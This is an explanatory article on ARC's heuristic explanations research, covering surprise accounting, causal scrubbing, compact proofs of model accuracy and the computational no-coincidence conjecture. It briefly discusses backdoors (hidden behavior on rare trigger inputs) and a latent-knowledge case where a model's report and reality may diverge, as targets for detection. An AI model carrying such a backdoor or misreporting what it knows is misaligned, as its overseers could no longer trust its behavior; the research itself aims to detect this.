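A very simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR. If AND and OR are equally likely, this fact takes 1 bit to state. An OR gate with two unrelated inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits. The total falls to about 107.25 bits.

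The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the two inputs to the final gate form another pair, for 15 pairs in total. In the eight pairs where the circuit's inputs enter the trees, exactly one member has a NOT, so the two values are always opposite. In the other seven pairs, either both members have a NOT or neither does.

Whether opposite inputs lead to opposite outputs depends on the gates. If one gate is an AND and its counterpart is an OR, the outputs are always opposite. If both are ANDs, the outputs are never TRUE together, and if both are ORs, they are TRUE together half the time. These last two cases average a quarter, the same as for two unrelated coin flips. At this stage nobody has noticed a pattern in the gates, so matching and differing gates are equally likely, and the correlation halves at each layer, from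 −1 (always opposite) to −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125 at the last gate. This raises the probability of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. The 15 pairs add 15 bits to the explanation and reduce the remaining surprise by only slightly more than that.

In the last pattern, the bottom half has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. Describing this takes 7 more bits, one for each pair of gates. By De Morgan's laws, which state for example that NOT (A AND B) is the same as (NOT A) OR (NOT B), the bottom half is the negation of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

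| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Exhaustive check | 256 | 0 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR and pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR and patterns of all gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the full explanation depends on it. An algorithm that searched for one improvement at a time could easily stop there.

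The best explanation also depends on how much behavior there is to explain. Suppose someone has tried only 30 of the 256 inputs and seen TRUE each time. The final OR alone gives a total of about 13.5 bits, which is better than the full explanation's 23 bits. The full explanation becomes the better one once there are 54 results to explain. It also implies that the other 202 outputs are TRUE, because it describes the gates rather than the inputs tried. This matters for large networks, where nobody can try every input.

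### Why proofs and restatements do badly

The 23-bit explanation happens to be a proof. Any proof that a behavior always occurs leaves no surprise, but it may be far too long to find or write down, because it has to rule out every connection that could change the result. ARC relates this to the difficulty of proving that something lacks structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though this is the obvious estimate if we treat the digits as random.

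Suppose a program takes a 64-bit input, computes a 256-bit cryptographic hash of it (a scrambled number designed to look random), and outputs TRUE unless the hash is all zeros. If we treat the hashes as random, the chance that at least one input gives FALSE is about 2⁶⁴/2²⁵⁶, or 1 in 2¹⁹². The remaining surprise is a tiny fraction of a bit. An exhaustive proof would remove it but require computing about 18 billion billion hashes, and we have no reason to expect a much shorter proof. A heuristic explanation can stop where the hash looks random.

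A bare restatement, such as "The circuit outputs TRUE on every input", fails for a different reason. It is short and leaves no surprise, but it asserts 256 results without giving a reason for any of them, so it counts as 256 bits, the same as the exhaustive check. A better explanation has to identify something in the circuit that makes the results less of a coincidence.

### The comparison with description length

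Statisticians will recognize the general form of this measure. The minimum description length principle says to choose the model that gives the shortest total description of some data, counting both the model and whatever the model leaves unexplained. ARC compares surprise accounting with a close relative, the Bayesian information criterion. For a model with k adjustable parameters fitted to n data points, this criterion, converted to bits, is

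(k/2) × log₂ n + log₂(1/L),

where L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the data. The first term is a charge for the parameters, like the surprise of an explanation, and the second is the surprise that remains.

But minimum description length and surprise accounting measure different things. If the data are the circuit's 256 input-output pairs, minimum description length favors the simplest rule that fits them, such as "always output TRUE", which takes only a few bits to state. This rule would be a good replacement for the circuit, but it does not explain why this arrangement of gates always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and does not reward finding a simpler one.

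The connection is closer if we describe the circuit instead of its outputs. Someone who knows the layout needs 15 bits to specify which gates are ANDs and which are ORs, and 30 bits to specify which gate inputs have a NOT, or 45 in total. Given the patterns in the full explanation, the top half determines the bottom half and the final gate is fixed, so 22 bits are enough. The difference of 23 bits is exactly the surprise of the explanation. Neither this count nor surprise accounting includes the bits needed to state the patterns themselves.

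### Optimized weights and long explanations

Almost any useful behavior of a trained network would be very surprising in a network with random weights. Training selects the weights for their behavior, so this surprise need not mean that an explanation is missing something. ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization used to produce the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

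In the example they match. Hilton chose the gates of the top half at random, negated a copy to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR. This fixed 23 yes-or-no choices that a random circuit would have left open. The same test works for simple selection. If someone draws a million random circuits and keeps one with a one-in-a-million property, the surprise and the selection are both about 20 bits, so nothing is left to explain.

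Measuring how many bits of optimization gradient descent applies is much harder. ARC expects that it will have to build the explanation in parallel with training to account for how the network was optimized. That account would include any backdoor, a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on a rare trigger input.

An explanation can also be about as long as the thing it explains. Suppose a network has memorized the answers to 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions. A lookup table of the answers takes 1,000 bits and leaves none unexplained, so the total is no lower than with no explanation. ARC considers the table good enough if nothing has a lower total, though an explanation that uses how the network generalizes may well have one. This seems right for memorized facts, which may have no deeper reason inside the network. But the table has no entry for a new question, so an explanation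 can have the lowest available total and still be useless for judging a new case.

A very short explanation can take too much computation to be practical. ARC's example is AlphaZero, a system that learned to play board games without training on human games. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine everything about the finished network. This description is tiny compared with the network, so a score based only on length in bits would rate it very highly, but using it means repeating the whole training run. ARC tentatively suggests supplementing the short program with a series of longer programs that take less and less time to run.

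### Choosing what to treat as random

All of these totals depend on a baseline, the distribution of circuits from which this one might have come. The example assumes that AND and OR are equally likely and that each gate input has a NOT half the time. If ORs were three times as common as ANDs, noticing the final OR would add only 0.4 bits, but each pair of opposite gates would add 1.4 instead of 1, and the total for the full explanation would change only slightly, to about 25.3 bits. If the baseline included only circuits that always output TRUE, the behavior would not be surprising at all, and an empty explanation would be the best one. The baseline therefore has to be chosen independently of the behavior being explained, and surprise accounting has no rule for choosing it.

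There is also some choice about which bits to count. Saying that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit, but this leaves out the bits needed to specify which gate is being described. Picking one gate from 15 would take another 3.9 bits. The omission makes little difference here, because the final gate is an obvious place to look. But a search through billions of weights can find many coincidences, so it seems necessary to count some bits for choosing among them.

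Even the starting figure of 256 bits comes from treating the 256 outputs as independent coin flips, although the same gates produce all of them. Since 45 yes-or-no choices determine the circuit, there are at most 2⁴⁵ circuits, and any behavior one of them produces has a probability of at least 1 in 2⁴⁵ under the baseline. In a full calculation, no behavior could therefore carry more than 45 bits of surprise.

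The most serious objection is that surprise accounting measures how much someone has already understood but gives little help in understanding more. It can compare explanations once someone has decided what to treat as independent, but it does not supply those decisions, and making them may be most of the work. They were easy for the circuit because it has only two kinds of gate, arranged in a neat tree. In a language model, it is unclear whether to presume independence among single neurons, combinations of neurons, or something else.

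ARC's answer is to make the assumptions part of the search. It would start with a generic explanation that has many free parameters and adjust them by gradient descent to minimize the total surprise. In the circuit, the parameters would include whether each pair of gate inputs is the "same" or "different" with respect to NOT gates. In a real network, they might belong to a statistical model of the activations. This is a reasonable but partial answer. An algorithm could find the circuit's patterns without knowing De Morgan's laws, but someone still has to choose the general form of the explanation, and optimization can't find the right assumptions if they are outside that form.

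More recently, ARC has looked for a general form in ideas about compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A random string has high Kolmogorov complexity, even though calling it random describes everything important about it. Sophistication, a related measure, counts only the structure. Roughly, it is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set containing the string, where the set is small enough that the string looks like a randomly chosen member. For Hilton's circuit, the set would be all circuits of this layout whose bottom half negates the top half and whose final gate is an OR. The circuit is typical of this set, though very unusual among all circuits.

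A trained network's weights might likewise be typical of some distribution other than the random one, and an explanation would then be a description of that distribution. Researchers would have to discover the baseline instead of choosing it, and they would still need a way to find the distribution and compute with it in a reasonable time. The 2026 overview calls these thoughts half-baked and says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. It adds that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

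## How heuristic explanations differ from mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from a trained network's weights what algorithm it runs. They usually want an account that a person can follow, and they often explain only one behavior or one part of a network. ARC wants a complete explanation of a behavior, written for an algorithm to read. It could be as long as the network's list of weights and make no sense to a person. According to ARC, its approach differs in that a mathematical definition of "explanation" would allow software to find and use explanations automatically.

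Mechanistic interpretability and heuristic explanations often involve similar reasoning. ARC gives the example of two neurons in an image-recognition network that both detect curves, one at an early stage and one later. Researchers look at the weights connecting the two and conclude that the later detector relies on the early one. This doesn't follow from those weights alone, because another neuron could cancel the early detector's effect. Researchers assume there is no such neuron until someone points one out, and heuristic arguments use the same kind of default assumption.

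### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, most interpretability researchers still judged their explanations by methods they had devised for each case. *Causal Scrubbing*, published that year by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed a general test. A hypothesis consists of a diagram of the network's computation, a simpler diagram of what the network is supposedly computing, and a mapping from each step in the simpler diagram to a part of the network. Under the hypothesis, any part of the network without a counterpart is unimportant.

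Suppose a network takes three numbers and should answer "true" if the first or the second is greater than 3. Three internal parts, A, B and C, feed into a fourth, D. The hypothesis is that A checks the first number, B checks the second, D outputs true if either check succeeds, and C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test goes as follows.

1. D should be true for (5, 6, 7), so pick a random input for which it should also be true, such as (8, 0, 4).
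2. For (8, 0, 4), A should be true and B false. Pick a random input that gives A the same value, such as (9, 1, 2), and another that does so for B, such as (2, 3, 8).
3. A should depend only on the first number, so keep the 9 but take the other two numbers from another random input. Treat B in the same way, keeping the second number.
4. Take C's activation from any input at all.
5. Run D on this mixture and compare the network's final output with the right answer for (5, 6, 7).

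If the hypothesis is correct, these swaps should not affect the network's performance. The researchers repeat the procedure for many inputs and calculate how much of the performance remains. A score of 100% means the loss is unchanged, and 0% means it is as high as it would be if the correct answers were shuffled. They swap in activations from other inputs instead of setting them to zero because the network may never normally encounter zeros, and that alone could lower performance.

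Redwood Research tried the method on two small transformers, the type of network used in language models. One checked whether parentheses were balanced. The hypothesis concerned three of its attention heads, which gather information from different positions in the text. Two supposedly checked that the sequence began with an open parenthesis and had equal numbers of each kind, while the third checked that nothing closed before it opened. Adding an account of how the first two heads worked gave a score of 88%, adding one for the third head instead gave 84%, and adding both gave 72%. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, in this case involving up to 51 different inputs in a single run, so they have more chances to fail.

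The other experiment was about induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when A appears again. A simple hypothesis about the attention heads responsible recovered 35% of the model's performance. A revised hypothesis, which let the heads compare three consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one and added other routes for information, recovered 86%.

It is hard to say how good 86% is. A few months later, one of the researchers commented, "I don't really know what those numbers mean", and was unsure whether such explanations were good enough for alignment or so incomplete as to be useless. In another comment, looking back on the project, Buck Shlegeris said he thought its main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability. He doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network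 that isn't a toy. Another commenter replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

### Samples and canceling errors

Redwood Research credits ARC's work as a strong influence on causal scrubbing, which has much in common with a heuristic explanation. When a hypothesis gives no connection between two activations, causal scrubbing draws them from separate inputs, which makes them independent. This applies the presumption of independence experimentally. In both approaches, a further argument can overturn the conclusion, and an algorithm can check the explanation even if no one understands it.

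Causal scrubbing measures the effect of swapping activations between inputs by running the network on samples, whereas a heuristic estimator would deduce an estimate from the weights. The test therefore depends on which inputs the dataset contains. If a hypothesis concerns texts with a particular first name at three positions and a particular surname at three others, the dataset may contain only one such text, leaving no other text to swap with.

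The test also cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data, which is a serious limitation for finding latent knowledge. In the SmartVault's trusted data, "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" are always both true or both false, so a hypothesis that confused the two would get the same score as one that did not.

A false hypothesis can also pass because its errors cancel. Suppose a network uses a rule of thumb, and another component suppresses the rule where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, that component only hurts performance. If the hypothesis omits both this component and a helpful one, scrubbing removes both influences, and the score may hardly change. Scrubbing can also reduce noise that hurts performance. If two noise terms each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, their sum has a variance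 of 3, but drawing them from separate inputs reduces this to 2.

Redwood Research suggests exposing important omissions in a hypothesis by letting an adversary add the details that would change the score most. Heuristic estimators face a similar problem with cherry-picked arguments. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares three formal tests of explanations and ranks causal scrubbing as the most permissive, so passing it is weaker evidence than passing a stricter test.

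### Turning explanations into proofs

A proof has to cover the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained, so it cannot rely on chance cancellation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a project ARC funded, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of a small transformer to prove lower bounds on its accuracy. They trained 151 copies, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average the models were right 99.92% of the time.

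The models use a simple method. Their single attention head gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 with every step up in size, so the largest usually dominates. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output. The direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so a computer can test every one, which is a proof by brute force. To shorten this proof, Gross and colleagues used the explanation to reduce the number of cases. For example, the model is right on the input (5, 20, 60, 12) if it is right on all the simpler inputs that keep the largest number and the last number and contain at most one other number from the original, such as (5, 5, 60, 12) and (20, 20, 60, 12). The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, so the proof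 is called "cubic".

Sub-cubic proofs are shorter still because they find the worst case for different parts of the model separately. This loses accuracy when two parts depend on the same number, since the worst case for each part may use a different value of it. The "mean+diff" trick recovers some of this accuracy by moving most of the shared number's effect into one of the parts. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and measured the length of each proof by the amount of arithmetic needed to check it. The bounds below are averages over the 151 models.

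| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the "mean+diff" trick | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Reducing the computation by a further factor of only 16 loses another 25 points. The last two rows show that using the model's structure better can double the bound for a proof of about the same length.

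Shorter proofs also tended to leave fewer free parameters unexplained. Among proofs that used the same simplification of the attention head, bounds were tighter for models that the simplification fitted better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation for accuracy and simplicity. ARC compares the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound to the two parts of surprise accounting. However, the evidence comes from a one-layer model on a toy task, and Gross and colleagues say that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. The researchers had to find the explanation before they could turn it into a proof.

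### Noise without structure

The main obstacle to a useful proof was structureless noise. The attention weights depend on a product of several matrices (grids of numbers), and this product is close to a very simple matrix that records only the size of each number. Replacing the whole product with that simple matrix causes a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying also causes small individual errors, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer guarantees anything useful. Multiplying out the matrices would solve the problem, but they were simplified to avoid that work.

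A sum of 10,000 errors, each either +1 or −1, can reach 10,000 in the worst case, but if the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, its size is typically about 100. A proof that uses the smaller figure has to show that the errors mostly cancel, and there may be no short reason why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common in neural networks, and suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of the typical case.

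ARC had already concluded that proofs about large networks were unworkable as a long-term goal. A heuristic explanation would presume that the errors are unrelated. As a test, Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same model. It roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

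This is encouraging, but it isn't a demanding test. A lower bound is supposed to be cautious, and running the model on a few thousand random inputs would also give a close estimate. Dropping the demand for proof also removes the guarantee. A proof has to allow for the possibility that errors coincide on a few rare inputs, but a heuristic explanation will miss this unless the search finds the connection. ARC's approach therefore depends on a thorough enough search, which Wu's example doesn't test because a person wrote the explanation.

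### Mathematics or stories

ARC's post *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* (2024) prompted a long exchange in the comments about the choice between these approaches. The post includes a diagram in which heuristic explanations support all of ARC's other goals. Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher with a background in mathematics who had spent about three months on a work trial at ARC, thought the diagram put too much weight on an idea with little evidence. He considered independence assumptions worth studying but saw no reason to expect them to be the natural way to explain networks. He compared that expectation to Stephen Wolfram's belief that a theory of all physics will come from cellular automata, which are simple grid-based programs.

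Vaintrob expects good explanations to depend on particular features of the world and of learning, such as approximate symmetries or different behavior at different scales. Researchers would discover these one phenomenon at a time, in what he calls "story-centric" work. He asked, for example, what the right independence assumption would be for a network that recognizes the random texture of a cat's fur, and said ARC had no guess. He also disputed ARC's reading of the compact proofs, arguing that the natural way to relax a proof is more general interpretability.

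Hilton called Vaintrob's critique probably the best he had read of the agenda since ARC began working on heuristic explanations. He was comfortable defending the claim that explanations should be primarily mathematical, and thought that something like surprise accounting was a promising way to judge them. He considered independence assumptions a reasonable best guess but said ARC shouldn't be too attached to them, which concedes a good deal because they were Vaintrob's main target. He also thought the detailed conditions on estimators were probably too specific and that ARC had focused on them too much.

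Hilton defended the mathematical approach by arguing that stories can't describe concepts people have no words for, and that AI systems may already have such concepts. It is also unclear how anyone could analyze stories theoretically, which ARC needs to do because it plans for the worst case. Vaintrob's point that networks are complicated did not persuade him, because a simple, automated training process produces that complexity and a similar process might be able to find explanations for it. This reasoning doesn't apply to biological brains, which don't come from training of this kind.

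Hilton also argued that mechanistic interpretability had rarely beaten simpler methods at practical tasks. He considered ARC's approach unproven too, and favored pursuing several approaches. Vaintrob replied that practical use is the wrong test for a young science, since Darwin's theory deserved credit before anyone used it to breed better crops. He pointed to progress in finding meaningful features inside networks. Another commenter objected that human-written explanations still account for approximately none of a language model's performance, and Vaintrob agreed.

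More recent work gives Hilton's complaint some support. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behavior. Agents with interpretability tools that read the model's activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript. This is evidence against those tools for this task, but it doesn't show that ARC's alternative would do better.

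Mechanistic interpretability can also be mathematical. Geiger et al. (2025) describe causal scrubbing, sparse autoencoders (a method for finding features in activations) and many other interpretability methods in a single formal language, with precise definitions of features and degrees of faithfulness. Researchers can therefore make interpretability more rigorous without adopting ARC's independence assumptions, though a formal language for testing explanations doesn't by itself provide a way to find them.

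Vaintrob worried that ARC might formalize the wrong thing, though he didn't object to mathematics as such. Physicists developed renormalization, a way of simplifying systems with many interacting parts, after noticing regularities in real materials. He doubted that they would have found it by analyzing arbitrary systems. Hilton replied that their views were not far apart, and that ARC was already trying to turn interpretability stories about toy models into semi-formal explanations. Wu's work was an early example, and ARC later built AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks.

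In *steelmanning heuristic arguments*, Vaintrob later withdrew his criticism that combining logic with statistical modeling in a single theory was unworkable. A conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had convinced him of the importance of the no-coincidence principle, the claim that a sufficiently unlikely-looking mathematical regularity always has an explanation. If surprising behavior in a circuit has an explanation, it may be partly a proof and partly a statistical pattern, so a theory of such explanations would need both logic and statistics. He still thought that examples like twin primes were a poor introduction to the idea, that its most ambitious versions would fail because of problems from logic and cryptography, and that ARC lacked results exciting enough to show that the field was productive.

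## Does every regularity have an explanation?

ARC plans to check a new prediction against the usual explanation for a network's behavior, which is possible only if the behavior has an explanation. *Returning to ARC* therefore lists the claim that all computational phenomena have good explanations as one of the plan's two bets. The other is that people or algorithms can find these explanations. That bet could fail even if the explanations always exist.

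ARC takes the idea from pure mathematics. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, calls it the no-coincidence principle: if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. His main example is the digits of π. Nobody has proved that the digits don't eventually become all 0s and 1s, yet mathematicians are confident that they have no bias. Gowers argues that any bias would need a reason, and that almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a visible bias within the first million digits. The 62.8 trillion digits computed when he wrote showed no sign of bias.

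A reason in this sense need not be a proof. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. This pattern is known as Chebyshev's bias. Mathematicians understand it heuristically, but their only proofs assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

### A conjecture about reversible circuits

It is hard to argue about whether such an informal principle is true, so in 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated a precise version for reversible circuits. ARC published it in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. In a reversible circuit, every gate turns different inputs into different outputs, so the whole circuit can be run backward. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits C that take and return 3n bits. The property P(C) holds if no input ending in n zeros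 produces an output that also ends in n zeros. We will call such a circuit zero-avoiding.

To see how unlikely this is, suppose the circuit shuffles all the strings of 3n bits at random. For n = 2 there are 64 strings, and 16 of them end in 00. Each of those 16 has a 1/4 chance of producing an output that ends in 00, so the chance that none of them does is about (3/4)¹⁶, or 1 in 100. In general there are 2²ⁿ inputs to consider, each with a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ, and the probability that all of them miss is

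(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

| n | Bits in the circuit's input | Inputs ending in n zeros | Chance that the circuit is zero-avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 in 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 9 | 64 | 1 in 5,100 |
| 4 | 12 | 256 | 1 in 15 million |
| 5 | 15 | 1,024 | 1 in 130 trillion |
| 10 | 30 | 1,048,576 | 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ |

These figures treat the outputs as independent, but a shuffle never gives two inputs the same output, so the exact chances are lower (1 in 70 for n = 1).

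Whether a property would be an outrageous coincidence depends on the number of circuits as well as the chance that each one has it. ARC's suggested distribution has n² layers of n gates, each acting on three bits and drawn from the 8! = 40,320 possible reversible gates. For n = 20, about 231,000 bits are enough to specify any such circuit. If these circuits behaved like random shuffles, the chance that each is zero-avoiding would be about 1 in 2 to the power of 1.5 million, so we should not expect even one to have the property. For n = 10, there are enough circuits that some could have it by luck, so the argument applies only to large circuits.

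However, zero-avoiding circuits of every size do exist. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones. ARC conjectures that every zero-avoiding circuit has some special structure of this kind, and that a short text can describe it.

### What the verifier has to do

Formally, the conjecture says that a certain verifier V exists. V is a program that receives a circuit C and a string of advice, π, and either accepts or rejects. Its running time must be polynomial, which means that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. V must meet two requirements:

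- For every zero-avoiding circuit, there is some π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

A verifier that accepts everything fails only the second requirement, because it accepts every random circuit, and one that rejects everything fails only the first, because it rejects the circuit that flips every bit.

V is allowed to accept some circuits that are not zero-avoiding, so the advice can be weaker than a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ different inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. The circuit is therefore zero-avoiding with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept all the zero-avoiding circuits of this type, but it may be unable to distinguish them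 from the rest. It can accept the whole group because hardly any random circuits leave a third of their bits unchanged.

ARC's first attempt at a conjecture used ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could handle these without any advice by trying a few random inputs. Many natural ways of generating random circuits also produce mostly constant circuits, so the behavior isn't surprising. Sampling does not help with reversible circuits, because an input that breaks zero avoidance is usually too rare to find. ARC also considered counting triangles in random graphs (sets of points joined by lines). It proved a no-coincidence principle there, but regarded the reason as uninteresting because the setting was too simple.

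### The link to NP and coNP

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Deciding whether a circuit is zero-avoiding is in coNP, because a single input that breaks the property certifies a "no". A "yes" has no obvious short certificate, because the certificate would have to show that none of the 2²ⁿ inputs breaks the property.

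ARC also shows that the problem is at least as hard as any other in coNP. Take any circuit D that reads n bits and outputs one bit. Build a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, that changes nothing if D(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0. If z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The reversible circuit is therefore zero-avoiding exactly when D never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote states the reverse, which appears to be a slip.) Deciding whether an arbitrary circuit ever outputs 1 is a standard hard problem.

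If V had to reject every circuit that is not zero-avoiding, instead of 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC and most complexity theorists think is false. In the discussion below *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC's researchers explain that the allowance for error matters so much because it lets V accept a circuit for any feature that random circuits almost never have, such as unusual proportions of the different gates. V doesn't have to check whether the feature leads to zero avoidance.

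A proof that NP = coNP would also prove the conjecture, since a verifier that made no mistakes would then exist. A bad choice of random circuits could also make the conjecture trivially true. One commenter pointed out that a circuit built only from Toffoli gates, which flip one bit when two others are both 1, leaves a string of zeros unchanged. No such circuit is zero-avoiding, so a verifier that rejected everything would succeed. ARC's suggested distribution avoids this by using all 40,320 gates.

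Refuting the conjecture would require showing that every polynomial-time verifier either misses a zero-avoiding circuit or accepts too many random ones. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points out that a refutation would imply that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P ≠ NP, one of the most famous unproved statements in mathematics (P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time). Another commenter argued that nobody could prove that a particular family of circuits was a counterexample, because the proof that its members are zero-avoiding could serve as the advice. Neyman replied that a refutation could still show that every verifier fails on some circuit without identifying the circuit.

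Proving the conjecture looks no easier. ARC suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it, because a proof would have to show that no circuit is zero-avoiding by chance. ARC still thinks someone could realistically find a specific verifier that probably works, though confidence in it would have to rest on a heuristic argument.

### The record in mathematics

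The best evidence for the principle is how often mathematicians have found reasons for apparent coincidences. Gowers gives the example of

e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925…

An arbitrary number has roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of being as close to a whole number as e^(π√163) is. Number theory explains the closeness by giving a natural way to write e^(π√163) as a series. The first two terms, 640320³ and 744, are whole numbers, and the remaining terms are extremely small. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano extends the argument to physics and computer simulations, where he says people have eventually understood the surprising results in essentially every case.

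There is also a little direct evidence. Neyman reports that ARC sampled small zero-avoiding circuits, and that the structure responsible was immediately evident in each. He acknowledges that this does not settle the question for large circuits, which are the ones the conjecture is about.

The mathematical record may be biased toward explained coincidences, because those are the ones people remember. An unexplained coincidence may look like an unsolved problem or go unnoticed. Mathematicians also choose what to study. Gowers restricts his principle to statements that are sufficiently natural, and the weights of a trained network may not qualify. In *Opinion 90*, the mathematician Doron Zeilberger writes that most of his colleagues take for granted that every coincidence has a reason, a belief he calls unproved and unprovable. *Extraordinary Types* (2020) describes a philosophical view on which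 only experience can show which facts have explanations. On that view, successes in number theory provide little evidence about neural networks.

A commenter on ARC's post went further, drawing on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that there is often no shortcut to running a computation. He argued that most true statements are arbitrary and have no explanation shorter than checking them, and that mathematicians avoid such statements through good taste. Hilton answered that the principle can use a statement's complexity instead of taste. Ten bits can specify any of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten of them will be, and nobody should expect reasons for those ten. The principle applies only when a coincidence is much too unlikely for the number of candidates to account for it, as with zero avoidance in large circuits. This answer deals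 with most arbitrary truths but not with selective memory, since it leaves open whether the very unlikely cases have always turned out to have reasons.

### Candidate counterexamples

Many proposed counterexamples are true for no known reason, but they are not coincidences. In an answer published by Edge, the physicist Freeman Dyson gave an example he thought was true but unprovable, that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. This is what we should expect if the digits are effectively random, since only one or two powers of five have any given number of digits. Once someone has checked the small cases, the chance of a later exception is tiny. *refuting NCP*, a skeptic's working notes, considers random logical formulas that almost certainly have no solution, even though proofs of this are usually exponentially long. Having no solution is again the expected outcome,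 so the principle does not require a reason for it.

Mathematical logic provides a more serious objection. Gödel showed that some fairly short statements have only enormously long proofs. ARC replies that a reason need not be a proof, but a critic in the comments argued that any formal system of heuristic arguments would have similar gaps. Such a gap would matter if someone could turn it into a zero-avoiding circuit for which no advice is acceptable. This is hard because a circuit built to encode a statement from logic would probably have features that random circuits lack, and V could accept it because of those features. A counterexample has to be zero-avoiding and look random in every respect that short advice could point out.

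Cryptographers build things that look random but are not. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but its code reveals nothing about how. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore obfuscating a reversible circuit by making many small random changes, none of which affects its outputs. The method's security depends on a new assumption about long random reversible circuits, which builds on an earlier conjecture by Gowers. If the method works, someone could disguise the circuit that flips every bit so that nobody could find out in a reasonable time why it is zero-avoiding.

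This would not refute the conjecture. The advice could consist of the original circuit and a list of the changes, and V could repeat the changes and confirm that they produce the disguised version. The explanation would exist, but someone who had only the finished circuit could not find it. Obfuscation therefore threatens ARC's bet on finding explanations much more than it threatens the conjecture, and it is why ARC wants to watch networks as they train. A true counterexample could not have a short history of this kind. Nobody has produced one, though ARC says that many theoretical computer scientists expect the conjecture to be false.

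### Attempts since 2025

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* examines whether the 99% could be raised. Suppose V wrongly accepts some circuits. Because deciding zero avoidance is as hard as any problem in coNP, each circuit C can be translated into another circuit, f(C), that is zero-avoiding unless C is one of V's mistakes. A new verifier can then require advice for both C and f(C). Every zero-avoiding circuit still passes, but a circuit that is not zero-avoiding passes only if V wrongly accepts both it and its translation. If this check always catches at least a fixed share of the mistakes, repeating it brings the error rate as close to zero as desired.

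The post does not prove that suitable translations exist, and its author leans toward thinking the conjecture is false. ARC's researchers found the stronger version plausible as long as the verifier's running time is allowed to grow steeply as the permitted error shrinks. If the time grew slowly enough, a verifier could make no mistakes, which would mean that NP = coNP.

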